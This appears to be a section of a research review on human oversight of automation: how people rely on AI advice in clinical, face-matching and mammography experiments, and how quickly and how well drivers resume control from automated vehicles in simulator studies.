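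Many clinicians had made up their minds before the recommendation appeared. In 31 of the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, they had already answered and moved on. In the other 71, they changed to a wrong answer twice, and in six cases they gave a wrong first answer after seeing the recommendation. So the bad advice can have misled them in eight cases at most. Correct recommendations had little more influence. Of the 306 decisions with one, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 15 and kept a wrong answer in 51.

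Decisions were nevertheless more often correct with recommendations than with no help. Mastrianni and colleagues credit the recommendations with prompting people to reconsider, but the timing of the answers casts doubt on this explanation. When a recommendation was due, 64 per cent of the answers clinicians settled on before it appeared were correct. With the summary alone, which showed the same information up to that point, the figure was 55 per cent. The recommendations themselves can explain only a small part of that gap.

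Committing to an answer too early was a greater danger in this experiment than deferring to the machine. In about half of the decisions, clinicians chose an answer before they had heard the results of the physical examination, and they revised only 11 per cent of their answers. This might reflect expertise or haste. Their accuracy was modest, but the experimenters had deliberately made most of the cases borderline. The clinicians ran out of time in only eight of 816 decisions.

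Two earlier experiments with non-experts, summarised in the trauma paper, may help to reconcile these results. Rastogi and colleagues showed people a prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues asked people for a judgement before giving them advice, and those with more time were more willing to accept the advice. In both experiments, people with less time stayed closer to whichever came first, the prediction or their own judgement. Whether hurried operators follow or ignore the machine may therefore depend partly on whether they see its advice before or after making their own judgement, and designers can control that order.

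### How much is due to the clock

Some researchers treat the link between time pressure and reliance as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) describes a test of a new measure of reliance in which people build web applications with AI tools in either one hour or four. The paper assumes that a valid measure must give higher scores in the one-hour condition. It cites the face-matching and hotel-review experiments, among other evidence, but those experiments support the link less firmly than this assumption requires.

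Wrong advice also misleads people who have no deadline. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced readers. Expertise gave only partial protection against wrong suggestions. Part of each gap reflects help from the correct suggestions, so the gaps overstate how far the wrong ones lowered accuracy below the readers' unaided level.

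A smaller study in the same review avoids that problem by comparing readers with and without software. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases. For cancers that the software failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without it and 39 per cent with it. An aid can therefore mislead as much by failing to flag something as by making a wrong suggestion, which matches the definition of automation bias.

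Wrong advice from a human may do as much harm as wrong advice from a machine. In another experiment Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. People also make too little use of good advice. Fifty physicians working through complex written cases scored a median of 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. As with the faces, people who had access to a more accurate system did not match its accuracy.

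*Putting a Human in the Loop*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, reports an experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich, working without time pressure, predicted other people's results in a mathematics test. They had short profiles of the test-takers and estimates from a statistical model or from other people. When the students could adjust these estimates, they were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and their corrections to large errors also tended to be smaller. On average, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The students may have had no way of recognising a large error, because a short profile gives little information about a test result. Human reviewers are often in that position, and more time would not have helped.

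More effort doesn't reliably help either. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 online participants diagnosed an invented disease in computer-generated creatures, with help from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild and was offered a £1.50 bonus. The other read that it was life-threatening and was offered £4.50 for meeting a stricter accuracy target. Neither group had a deadline. The high-stakes group took longer over the aided decisions but made more errors when the AI was wrong. Their median self-reliance was 0.33, compared with 0.42 in the low-stakes group, a difference just short of statistical significance.

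In the low-stakes group, people who spent longer on a case were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. In the statistical model, high stakes reduced this benefit of extra time to almost zero. This suggests that longer thought made no difference in the high-stakes group, rather than increasing deference, as Johnson describes it. People also tend to spend longer on cases they find hard, which makes any link between time and accuracy difficult to interpret.

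The face-matching data allow a rough estimate of how much time pressure contributes to the loss of accuracy. Unhurried people usually take five or six seconds to match a pair of faces, so a ten-second limit hardly constrains them. Yet when the system erred, participants lost 31 per cent of their correct answers at ten seconds, compared with 44 per cent at two seconds. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about 70 per cent of the loss at two seconds would have occurred without any real time pressure, and the remainder is statistically uncertain. Most of the failure seems to come from the difficulty of telling when the advice is wrong, but time pressure probably makes it worse, mainly by weakening people's own judgement so that they have less to set against the advice.

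### From screen tasks to real operators

These experiments are good at isolating causes. They can show that a person who is attentive and looking at the right screen may still accept a machine's error, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. The percentages they report are much less useful for forecasting.

The AI was wrong in 30 per cent of the main test cases in the radiologist and stakes experiments, and in half of the hotel reviews. Systems in real use usually err far less often. None of these experiments varied the AI's reliability while keeping the rest of the task the same, so they don't test the prediction that reviewers catch a smaller share of a more reliable system's errors.

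Artificial tasks may also make people look worse than they are. A wrong answer in a web experiment doesn't harm a patient, and the face-matching participants could not look again at the evidence, as a passport officer can. Sánchez also reviews a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no worse. So an aid that can badly mislead radiologists in a laboratory can still improve the results of a screening programme. But the trial's totals don't show how often the readers caught the software's mistakes, which is the evidence needed to claim that human review makes the software safe.

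Time pressure at work also tends to differ from time pressure in experiments. Pathologists have a pile of specimens to get through rather than a time limit for each one. Hua and colleagues cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control, and research suggesting that a limit on a whole batch can do more harm than a limit on each item. According to *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, a 2026 study of face recognition in Italy, trained operators usually have no strict time limit and can check repeatedly, but they are responsible for the consequences. In the stakes experiment, that kind of pressure made decisions slower but no better.

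The largest difference is between judging a case and taking control. A participant in a screen task knows when the next case will arrive and only has to press a key, whereas a driver who has not been actively driving must also regain awareness of the situation and control the car. Delay also matters more for the driver, because a late swerve may be useless, while a late answer about two photographs can still be used.

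## Simulator experiments on how long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have measured how long drivers take to resume control in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in simulators. A simulator lets them show a distracted driver a crash ahead without endangering anyone, and repeat the same crash for the next driver. The average times they report range from under one second to almost twenty seconds, mainly because they give drivers very different tasks.

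### A typical experiment

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) used a fairly standard set-up. Volunteers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology did an n-back task while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. In this task, a person follows a series of items and says whether each one matches the item a fixed number of steps earlier. Between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation came on, the system issued a takeover request because a collision blocked the road seven seconds ahead, and the volunteers had to drop the task and drive. Each volunteer did this nine times.

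Other experiments vary the distraction, the warning or the event. In *Highly automated driving*, drivers could read a text on a side screen until they received a visual alert and an audio prompt. They then had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. In *Steering through Time* (2026), participants from Villanova University did an n-back task, had a phone conversation or had no task before taking over because of a pedestrian or a crash.

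Gold's group, who ran the motorway experiment, listed four delays that researchers can measure after the request: how long the driver takes to first move their gaze, to look at the road, to put their hands on the wheel, and to take over (the takeover time). Some researchers also record when the driver first glances at a mirror.

### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These yielded 520 mean takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one condition. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Drivers who only had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, near the bottom of the range. The longest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

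Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study, such as drivers with and without a task. Everything else stays the same within each pair, so the comparison can show what caused the difference, but each comparison uses data from only 4 to 17 studies.

Second, they correlated 18 features of the experiments with all the mean times. This uses far more data but can mislead. For example, drivers who had to choose between braking and steering took over in 2.66 seconds on average, while drivers who only had to keep the car in its lane on a straight road took 3.43 seconds. This difference arose because experimenters had mostly put the hard decisions in urgent situations, not because harder decisions make people faster.

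Third, they fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant, and allows for some studies producing longer times than others for unknown reasons. With rounded figures, it is

ln(takeover time) = 1.062 + 0.285 (Level 3 or above) − 0.213 (audible request) − 0.180 (vibrating request) + 0.098 (visual task) + 0.231 (handheld device) + 0.182 (other traffic to consider) − 0.219 (medium urgency) or − 0.466 (high urgency).

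Each number is added only if its feature is present. For a Level 3 car that sounds an urgent request while the driver watches a fixed screen and no other traffic matters, the terms add up to 0.766, which corresponds to 2.15 seconds. Because the model uses the logarithm of the time, further features multiply the time instead of adding to it. A handheld device increases it by 26 per cent, to 2.71 seconds. With the device, traffic and low urgency together, the predicted time is about 5.2 seconds.

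The model leaves a good deal of variance unexplained, more than three times as much between studies as within them. Speed, the loudness of the warning and drivers' tiredness may all contribute, but many papers don't report them.

### Tasks, warnings and practice

The within-study comparisons show most clearly what makes a takeover slower or faster. An asterisk marks figures based on five or fewer studies.

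| Difference between the conditions | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| Handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and without a task | +1.19 seconds* |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 seconds* |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 seconds |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 seconds* |
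| Request, compared with none | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request only | −1.41 seconds* |

Holding something delayed drivers much more than looking at something. In another experiment, Zhang's group found that moving the arms from the task to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the request. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, also found that tasks occupying the eyes, mind and hands lengthened takeovers more than tasks occupying only the eyes and mind. Part of the delay is therefore physical, since a driver who understands the danger immediately may still need to put down a tablet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and that a mounted screen could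 be safer.

Purely mental or auditory tasks had no clear effect on the mean time to resume control. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, whose results Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers in light traffic took 2.58 seconds without a task and 2.76 seconds during a phone conversation. Dense traffic had a larger effect, raising the time without a task to 3.52 seconds.

A purely visual request is a poor warning because a driver looking elsewhere may not see it. Adding other kinds of signal to one that is already effective helps less. Liang and colleagues also list an experiment by Yoon and colleagues in which people watching a video took over after 2.42 seconds with a visual request, 2.23 with sound, and 1.95 with sound, vibration and a visual signal together. In the studies Zhang's group compared, requests that indicated where the hazard was did not shorten the mean time to take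 over, though they might still help drivers choose the right response.

Drivers improve with practice and, as predicted, handle their first surprise worse than later ones. Practice also affects most of the published averages, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition. If a driver's first takeover is one second slower than the rest, it adds only about a tenth of a second to an average over nine takeovers. But a driver on a real road may go months between requests, so the first takeover is probably the most relevant.

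### Why slower takeovers vary more

When drivers take longer on average to resume control, their times also tend to vary more. In the 397 conditions for which Zhang and colleagues had both the mean and the standard deviation, the two had a correlation of 0.82.

Takeover times probably vary more when the average is longer because they have a minimum but no comparable maximum. Nobody can look up, find the wheel and steer instantly, so when everyone hurries, the times cluster just above the minimum. When something slows the takeover, drivers can differ more in how long they take to put down a phone, how many mirrors they check and when they feel ready. The multiplying effects in the model would also produce this pattern. A driver who takes 50 per cent longer than average is one second slower when the average is two seconds, but two seconds slower when it is four.

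A change that adds a second to the average can add several seconds for the slowest drivers. If using a handheld device makes every takeover 26 per cent longer, a driver who would have taken three seconds takes 3.8, and one who would have taken eight takes about ten.

### Taking time or needing it

Mean takeover times were 3.95 seconds at low urgency, 3.03 at medium urgency and 2.25 at high urgency. Low urgency meant that no collision was foreseeable or that one was at least about 15 seconds away. High urgency meant a time budget of roughly eight seconds or less, or an instruction to react as fast as possible. Because drivers took longer when they were in less danger, these times are a poor measure of how long drivers need to resume control.

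Zhang and colleagues explain these results using the psychologist Heikki Summala's work on braking in ordinary driving, which distinguished how quickly people can act from how quickly they are motivated to act. Drivers with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat before touching the controls. This could also explain why Zhang's group found no consistent effect of age, although some studies compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may be cautious enough to take over promptly.

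Short average response times in urgent experiments are also ambiguous, because they may partly reflect the exclusion of the slowest drivers. A collision ends the measurement, and drivers who never respond aren't counted in the mean. If nine drivers respond after 2.25 seconds and a tenth hits the obstacle without responding, the reported average is still 2.25 seconds.

Experiments that gave drivers different time budgets help show how much of the extra time drivers use. The results below come from Liang and colleagues, who list experiments by Wu et al., Shahini et al., Dogan et al., Clark and Feng, and Huang and Pitts.

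| Experiment | Time budgets (seconds) | Mean takeover times (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 |
| Shahini | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 |
| Dogan | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 |
| Clark and Feng | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 |
| Huang and Pitts | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 |

In these experiments, drivers delayed their first input by less than a quarter of a second for each extra second they had, and in two of the experiments they barely delayed it or didn't delay it at all. Wu's drivers had five times as long in the longest condition as in the shortest, but took only 50% longer to respond. This left drivers most of the extra time for what came after the first input.

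Manufacturers therefore can't use the average takeover time to decide how much warning to give. Drivers who average four seconds may spend two of them on sensible checking, and those who average two seconds may have steered before they looked. Zhang and colleagues say that their results can't establish a safe time budget, and that a short takeover time should not necessarily be a design goal. Researchers need separate measures to find out whether the extra time improves driving.

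### What later reviews add

Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis have since published a meta-analysis of 51 studies, summarised by NRSO, a Greek road-safety observatory. Sekadakis's *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving* gives the regression equation from this line of work. Each extra second of time budget is associated with a takeover 0.11 seconds later, which is close to the results in the table. Takeovers are 0.31 seconds later at Level 3 than at Level 2, which is also the direction Zhang and colleagues found.

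Zhang and colleagues found that urgency made takeovers faster, but in Sekadakis's equation an urgent takeover takes 2.3 seconds longer than one that is not urgent. The two analyses may be measuring different things. Zhang's group defined urgency largely by the time budget. Sekadakis's equation includes the time budget separately, so its urgency term may reflect other features of urgent scenarios, such as a harder choice of manoeuvre.

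The equation also predicts that takeovers get about 0.7 seconds shorter with each step up in traffic volume. When experimenters varied only the traffic, as Körber's team did, heavier traffic made takeovers longer. In the equation, alerting the driver is associated with a takeover 4.1 seconds shorter, seven times the reduction in Zhang's within-study comparisons. The equation relies on differences between studies, which vary in many ways at once, so comparisons within a single study deserve more weight on both points.

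It remains unclear whether older drivers take longer to resume control. The equation adds 0.034 seconds for each year of a group's mean age, or about 1.4 seconds for a difference of 40 years. Liang and colleagues discuss two experiments on age, one of which found that older drivers were slower (4.33 seconds compared with 3.61), while the other found no significant difference.

Sekadakis's own simulator experiment supports the idea that a slow takeover can be good. Drivers using a display that combined visual, audible and touch signals recognised the request sooner but took longer to complete the takeover, and they came dangerously close to other vehicles less often.

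In a 2026 review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues identify 23 factors that affect takeover time. They disagree with earlier practice mainly about the use of averages. Takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget based on the mean will be too short for a substantial minority of drivers. Liang and colleagues would have the car predict how long its driver will take at that moment and adjust the warning accordingly, which would require good predictions even for the drivers who are hardest to predict.

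### Failures without a request

All of this assumes that the system detects when it needs the driver to take over. In a silent failure, a central risk at Level 2, the automation makes a mistake and does not alert the driver.

Drivers can resume control well under favourable conditions. Mole and colleagues ran 15-second trials in which a simulated car entered a bend and at some point began to drift towards the edge of the lane. Drivers knew they had to keep the car on the road, and they took control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The car left the road in only 0.25 per cent of trials.

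The severity of the drift made a large difference to how soon they acted. On average, the time left before the car would cross the lane edge, measured at the moment of takeover, was

time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × time from failure to lane edge.

When the car would reach the edge three seconds after the failure, drivers took over after about 1.6 seconds, with 1.4 seconds left. When it would take six seconds, they took over after about 3.5 seconds, with 2.5 left. Each extra second delayed the response by 0.64 seconds, several times the delay in the experiments with requests. This difference fits the evidence accumulation account, because a gentle drift gives the driver less evidence of a problem than a sharp one does, while a tone is just as clear whether the obstacle is five seconds away or ten.

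In some trials, drivers also had to listen for target letters, which reduced the time left by about 0.1 seconds and probably made their responses more variable. About 61 per cent of the variability in the model's predictions came from the same person responding differently from one failure to the next, and about 35 per cent came from differences between people, so screening out slow drivers would not remove most of the slow responses. Mole and colleagues used the model to simulate plausible failures on real roads and predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes, despite the drivers' good record in the simulator.

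Drivers resume control less successfully when they have less reason to expect trouble or more to distract them. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites an experiment in which 75 per cent of participants could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning. In another experiment, even drivers who were watching the road strayed out of the lane.

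Silent failures in city traffic require drivers to notice a hazard that the car has missed. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers through six such failures. In one, a pedestrian crossed against a red light; in another, someone stepped out from behind a parked car. The hazard, or a clue to it such as the parked car, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. Drivers still failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15 per cent. On average, they acted only 1.1 seconds before the collision. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 15 metres in that time and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking.

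Drivers acted about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds later when the hazard was hidden at first than when it was in plain view. These figures may understate the usual delays, because three-quarters of the drivers had a display showing what the car had detected, what it planned to do, or both, and all of them had practised with a silent failure beforehand.

Drivers may have responded late because they saw the hazard and waited for the car to deal with it, or because they did not notice it. Drivers who reported better awareness were more likely to take over in time, which favours the second explanation. However, they rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had turned out.

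### How far the results apply to real roads

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang's meta-analysis used a real car. Drivers may hurry less in a simulator than they would on a road because they can't be hurt. More realistic simulators did not give consistently different times, but this is only mildly reassuring, since even the most realistic ones carry no risk of injury. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to real driving than its size. It is therefore more reasonable to believe that holding a phone delays a takeover than to rely on the figure of 1.33 seconds.

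Another problem is that many participants are young and come from universities. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), they had held licences or driven for an average of 3.6 years. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that participants also know they are in an experiment. They therefore have reason to expect that something will happen, and sometimes the experimenters tell them so. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) warned 24 drivers that the automation might cause collisions and that they would need to intervene. The automation then failed in all eight automated trials, each less than two minutes long.

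Such short drives hardly test vigilance, because 45 seconds of automation gives a volunteer little time to become bored, let alone fall asleep. Few of the experiments behind the usual averages allow for a sleeping driver, but some researchers do study sleep. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, drivers lay back at 45 degrees, and the car told them whether they were permitted to sleep. The takeover request gave them 30 seconds, after which the car stopped by itself.

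Collisions come from the slowest responses, which are hard to judge from an average. Körber's young drivers took 3.32 seconds on average in medium traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.44. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed response times, about one driver in 20 would need more than six seconds, and about one in 45 would need more than the seven seconds available. The range was wider when nothing was urgent. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

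Many of these experiments have about 20 participants. A group of that size has only an 18 per cent chance of including anyone from the slowest 1 per cent of drivers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the responses that lead to real accidents may be rarer than one in 100,000.

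## Simulator experiments on how well drivers act after taking over

A driver can take over quickly and still do the wrong thing. Gold and Bengler point out in *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles* that a driver who steers or brakes has not necessarily judged the situation correctly.

The motorway experiment by Gold and colleagues measured how quickly and how well drivers responded. It is probably the closest test of the claim that haste replaces judgement, because it included a comparison group of 13 people who drove the same road manually. They met the same crash, which the vehicle in front revealed five or seven seconds ahead, but heard no warning tone. Of the 32 drivers using automation, the researchers excluded four whose eye movements showed that they had been paying extra attention to the scene. This left 15 drivers with five seconds' warning and 13 with seven. Each met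 the crash only once, so the results describe first takeovers.

### Braking, swerving and checking

Drivers given five seconds' warning took 2.10 seconds on average to first brake or steer deliberately, while those given seven seconds took 2.89. The drivers with the longer warning therefore used about 0.8 of their two extra seconds before acting, which left them about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

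With more warning, more drivers steered around the wreck and fewer braked, although most in both groups still braked. The shorter warning overwhelmed three of the 15 drivers, who stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Drivers with less warning also looked in their mirrors and over their shoulders less often.

Gold and colleagues treat braking as a sign that the driver had too little time, and suggest that people braked to gain time to decide. If so, braking was a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know whether the middle lane was free, though it would endanger any car following closely behind.

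The researchers also measured how violent each manoeuvre was. A car's tyres have a limited amount of grip, which braking and turning share, so the combined acceleration is

√(braking² + sideways acceleration²).

As this approaches the limit, the car becomes unstable. The table shows the average peak for each group.

| Warning | After automated driving | Driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 6.8 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
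| 7 seconds | 5.7 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The drivers who had been using the automation drove significantly more roughly than the manual drivers at both warning times. The two automated groups did not differ significantly from each other. On this measure, the experiment shows that having been out of the loop makes a manoeuvre worse, but not that a shorter warning does.

The time left for the manoeuvre can't easily explain the gap in acceleration. Drivers taking over from automation with seven seconds' warning had about 4.1 seconds left when they first acted. Manual drivers with five seconds' warning had about 3.8 seconds left, excluding one who changed lanes before the crash came into view. The drivers taking over had slightly more time but reached about twice the acceleration. However, that manual group had only five people, and the early lane change may have lowered its average.

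Part of the difference comes from the choice of manoeuvre. Moving smoothly into a lane 3.5 metres away needs a peak sideways acceleration of 2π × 3.5 / T², where T is the time available. This is 2.6 m/s² for 2.9 seconds and 1.3 m/s² for 4.1 seconds. Stopping behind the wreck needs steady braking of about 5.7 m/s² for the average driver with five seconds' warning, and 4.1 m/s² with seven. A driver who brakes therefore looks rougher than one who swerves smoothly, even if braking was the more careful decision.

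Two other simulator studies found a similar pattern. In *Driver brake vs. steer response to sudden forward collision scenario*, a study of 48 volunteers, manual drivers tended to steer around the hazard, while drivers taking over from automation relied more on the brake and reacted later. Louw, Merat and Jamson (2014), in *Engaging with highly automated driving*, found that after periods of automation lasting only about a minute, drivers were slower than manual drivers to recognise a possible collision with a stationary vehicle, and then avoided it faster and more erratically. The same drivers had no apparent trouble with simple driving tasks after a takeover request, which suggests that the harm appears mainly when the driver has to work out what is happening.

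### Why the hands are ready first

In the motorway experiment, drivers looked at the road after 0.7 seconds with the shorter warning and 0.9 seconds with the longer one. They touched the wheel after 1.5 and 1.8 seconds, respectively. Two more seconds of warning delayed this contact by 0.3 seconds but delayed the drivers' first deliberate action by 0.8 seconds.

Drivers can reach for the wheel in response to a tone alone, because the movement is the same whatever the traffic is doing. To choose a manoeuvre, they need several pieces of information, which they mostly have to gather by looking at one thing after another. A single glance in the mirror, for example, shows where a vehicle is but gives little indication of its speed. Their hands can move in the meantime and are usually ready before they have chosen a manoeuvre, unless they are holding something.

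Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, divide a takeover into stages, roughly as follows. Drivers first respond intuitively, without full awareness of the situation, then gather enough information to choose and begin a manoeuvre, and finally carry it out. Of the 71 papers Cao and colleagues reviewed, 30 measured how long drivers took to switch off the automation, and 25 measured how long they took to begin a manoeuvre. Drivers can often switch off the automation by pressing a button, so some published times are probably poor measures of how well drivers understood the situation.

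*Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time, and Traffic Density* (2020) cites earlier experiments that found more crashes and higher accelerations in dense traffic. This is what we would expect if understanding traffic is the slow part of taking over. But the extra vehicles also blocked escape routes, so drivers may have understood the situation just as well as in lighter traffic and had fewer good options.

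### About two seconds' warning

In *Emergency, Automation Off* (2015), Mok, Johns and colleagues had 30 drivers watch a video while a simulated car drove itself. The automation then switched off two, five or eight seconds before a hazard in the road. Few drivers with two seconds got past the hazard safely, but most of those with five or eight did.

In *Vehicle Automation Emergency Scenario* (2021), Loeb, Vo-Phamhi and colleagues tested 60 teenagers, adults and people over 65 in a simulated Level 2 car. On a curve in a two-way road, the car reached the limits of its automation and signalled the driver to intervene 2.2 seconds before it would have crashed. Only 12 per cent of the drivers had their hands on the wheel at that moment, and 64 per cent had a foot near the pedals. Everyone who reacted within 0.65 seconds avoided the crash, and everyone who took longer than 0.9 seconds crashed.

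The often-repeated result that 53 per cent of the drivers crashed comes from *Exploring Driver Disengagement During AV/ADAS Operation*, an account of the study by the simulator company FAAC. According to FAAC, the car was travelling at about 48 km/h and steered into oncoming traffic, and 44 per cent of the older drivers failed to react, compared with 6 per cent of the others. FAAC is less exact in saying that almost half of the drivers had their feet away from the pedals, since Loeb and colleagues' figures imply 36 per cent.

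The cut-off times suggest that 2.2 seconds was too short for most drivers, although FAAC describes it as a close call that most should have been able to manage. In the experiments that Zhang's group combined, drivers who only had to brake for a conspicuous stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, which would have been barely fast enough in Loeb's test. If the 53 per cent figure is right, 47 per cent avoided the crash, and at least 35 per cent of all the drivers must have done so after starting with their hands off the wheel, so many of them evidently reacted about as fast as people can.

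In *Human Factors and Emergency Autonomous Vehicle Takeover* (2021), published by the injury research centre at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, Loeb concludes that owners of autonomous vehicles must stay alert and may need extra training. Alertness would help most if it let drivers notice the car drifting before the takeover request came. If the request comes with 2.2 seconds left, the driver has no time to compare manoeuvres, and only a practised or reflex response is fast enough.

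### From five seconds to sixty

Drivers generally perform better after taking over when they have a longer time budget. In the experiments that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, drivers with shorter budgets came closer to the obstacle, braked and swerved harder, steered less steadily and crashed more often. They also chose to brake more often, as people do in emergencies when driving manually. Across budgets of 3 to 30 seconds, drivers took over about 0.27 seconds later for each extra second of budget, which left them roughly 0.73 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

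Researchers disagree about how much time drivers need. The table gives some of the recommendations that Liang and colleagues collected from experiments by Wan and Wu, and by Mok, Gold, Shahini and Wu with their respective co-workers.

| Experiment | Budgets tested (seconds) | Recommended budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mok | 2, 5, 8 | 5 seconds |
| Gold | 5, 7 | at least 7 seconds |
| Shahini | 5, 8, 10 | at least 8 seconds |
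| Wan and Wu | 3, 6, 10, 15, 30, 60 | 10 seconds |
| Wu | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 15 seconds |

Speed doesn't account for these differences. Wu's drivers travelled at 60 km/h and Mok's at 72, yet Wu recommended three times as long. Tanshi and Söffker found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80. The researchers were partly answering different questions. Wan and Wu wanted a takeover that was efficient as well as safe, while Yin and Pan asked older people how the takeover felt and found they preferred 45 seconds to 15.

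Based on earlier studies, Liang and colleagues hypothesize that the quality of a takeover follows an inverted U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. With more time, quality rises to a peak and then slowly falls, because drivers given a very early request may become less alert or take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues call for experiments to measure the curve.

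There is good evidence that takeovers improve as the time budget grows, but it is much less certain that they get worse when the budget is very long. Liang and colleagues cite Huang and Pitts, among others, as evidence that very long budgets bring no further gain in safety, but Huang and Pitts tested only four and seven seconds. Most of the experiments behind the recommendations did not include a budget longer than the recommended one, so they could not have found a decline. Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high after the peak while comfort and efficiency fall, and the older people who preferred 45 seconds are a counterexample even to that fall. For safety, a curve that rises and then flattens fits the published results at least as well as one that rises and then falls.

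### What counts as a good takeover

The recommendations also differ because researchers disagree about what makes a takeover good. Three drivers approaching the motorway wreck might respond differently. Anna brakes hard and stops in her lane. Ben moves smoothly into the middle lane without looking. Carla checks her mirror and blind spot, then swerves late and sharply. Ben has the lowest peak acceleration and probably the shortest takeover time, but only Carla passes a test of whether the driver checked the lane. Counting collisions doesn't distinguish the three if the middle lane is empty, because none of them crashes, but Ben may hit someone if it is occupied.

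One of the most common measures is the minimum time to collision, the shortest time in which the car would have hit the obstacle if nothing had changed. Gold and co-workers treat a longer minimum as a sign of a better takeover. But Radlmayr and co-workers, cited by Liang and colleagues, object that drivers often achieve a longer minimum by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable. The measure also leaves out the car behind.

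Another popular measure is how much the car wanders in its lane, which 19 of the papers Cao and colleagues reviewed used. It works well when the driver only has to keep the car steady, but it can make a necessary lane change look like poor control.

Crashes are the least ambiguous outcome, but few researchers report them. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*. Eight of the studies gave crash rates and nine gave times to collision. Crash rates were lower in experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers no other task.

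Papers even define the start of the manoeuvre differently. Cao and colleagues found ten definitions, with steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees. A driver reaches a low threshold sooner, so the same response gives a shorter takeover time and appears to leave more time for the manoeuvre.

Gold and Bengler add that it can be hard to judge which manoeuvre was appropriate, partly because the judgement may involve ethics. Braking protects a driver who hasn't checked the next lane but puts the people behind at risk, and acceleration measurements can't determine how to weigh the driver's safety against theirs.

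### A worked example with slow drivers

Some drivers take much longer than average to take over, so a time budget that suits the average driver is too short for some. The number who run out of time depends on how much of the budget the manoeuvre needs.

Liang and colleagues list an experiment by Li, Blythe and co-workers in which older drivers who had been reading took over after 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Suppose their times followed a log-normal curve, whose two parameters are

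σ² = ln(1 + (1.84 / 4.33)²) = 0.166, so σ = 0.407

μ = ln(4.33) − σ²/2 = 1.383.

The share of drivers who need longer than t seconds is then 1 − Φ((ln t − μ) / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For seven seconds, (ln t − μ) / σ is 1.38, so about 8 per cent of drivers need longer than seven seconds.

Those drivers would not have begun to act when the seven seconds ran out, and the others also need time for the manoeuvre. Another team, Li, Wang and co-workers, tested buffers of three, four, five and six seconds and found that four seconds was the shortest that met the collision rate they had set in advance. A driver with a ten-second budget and a four-second buffer must therefore take over within six seconds.

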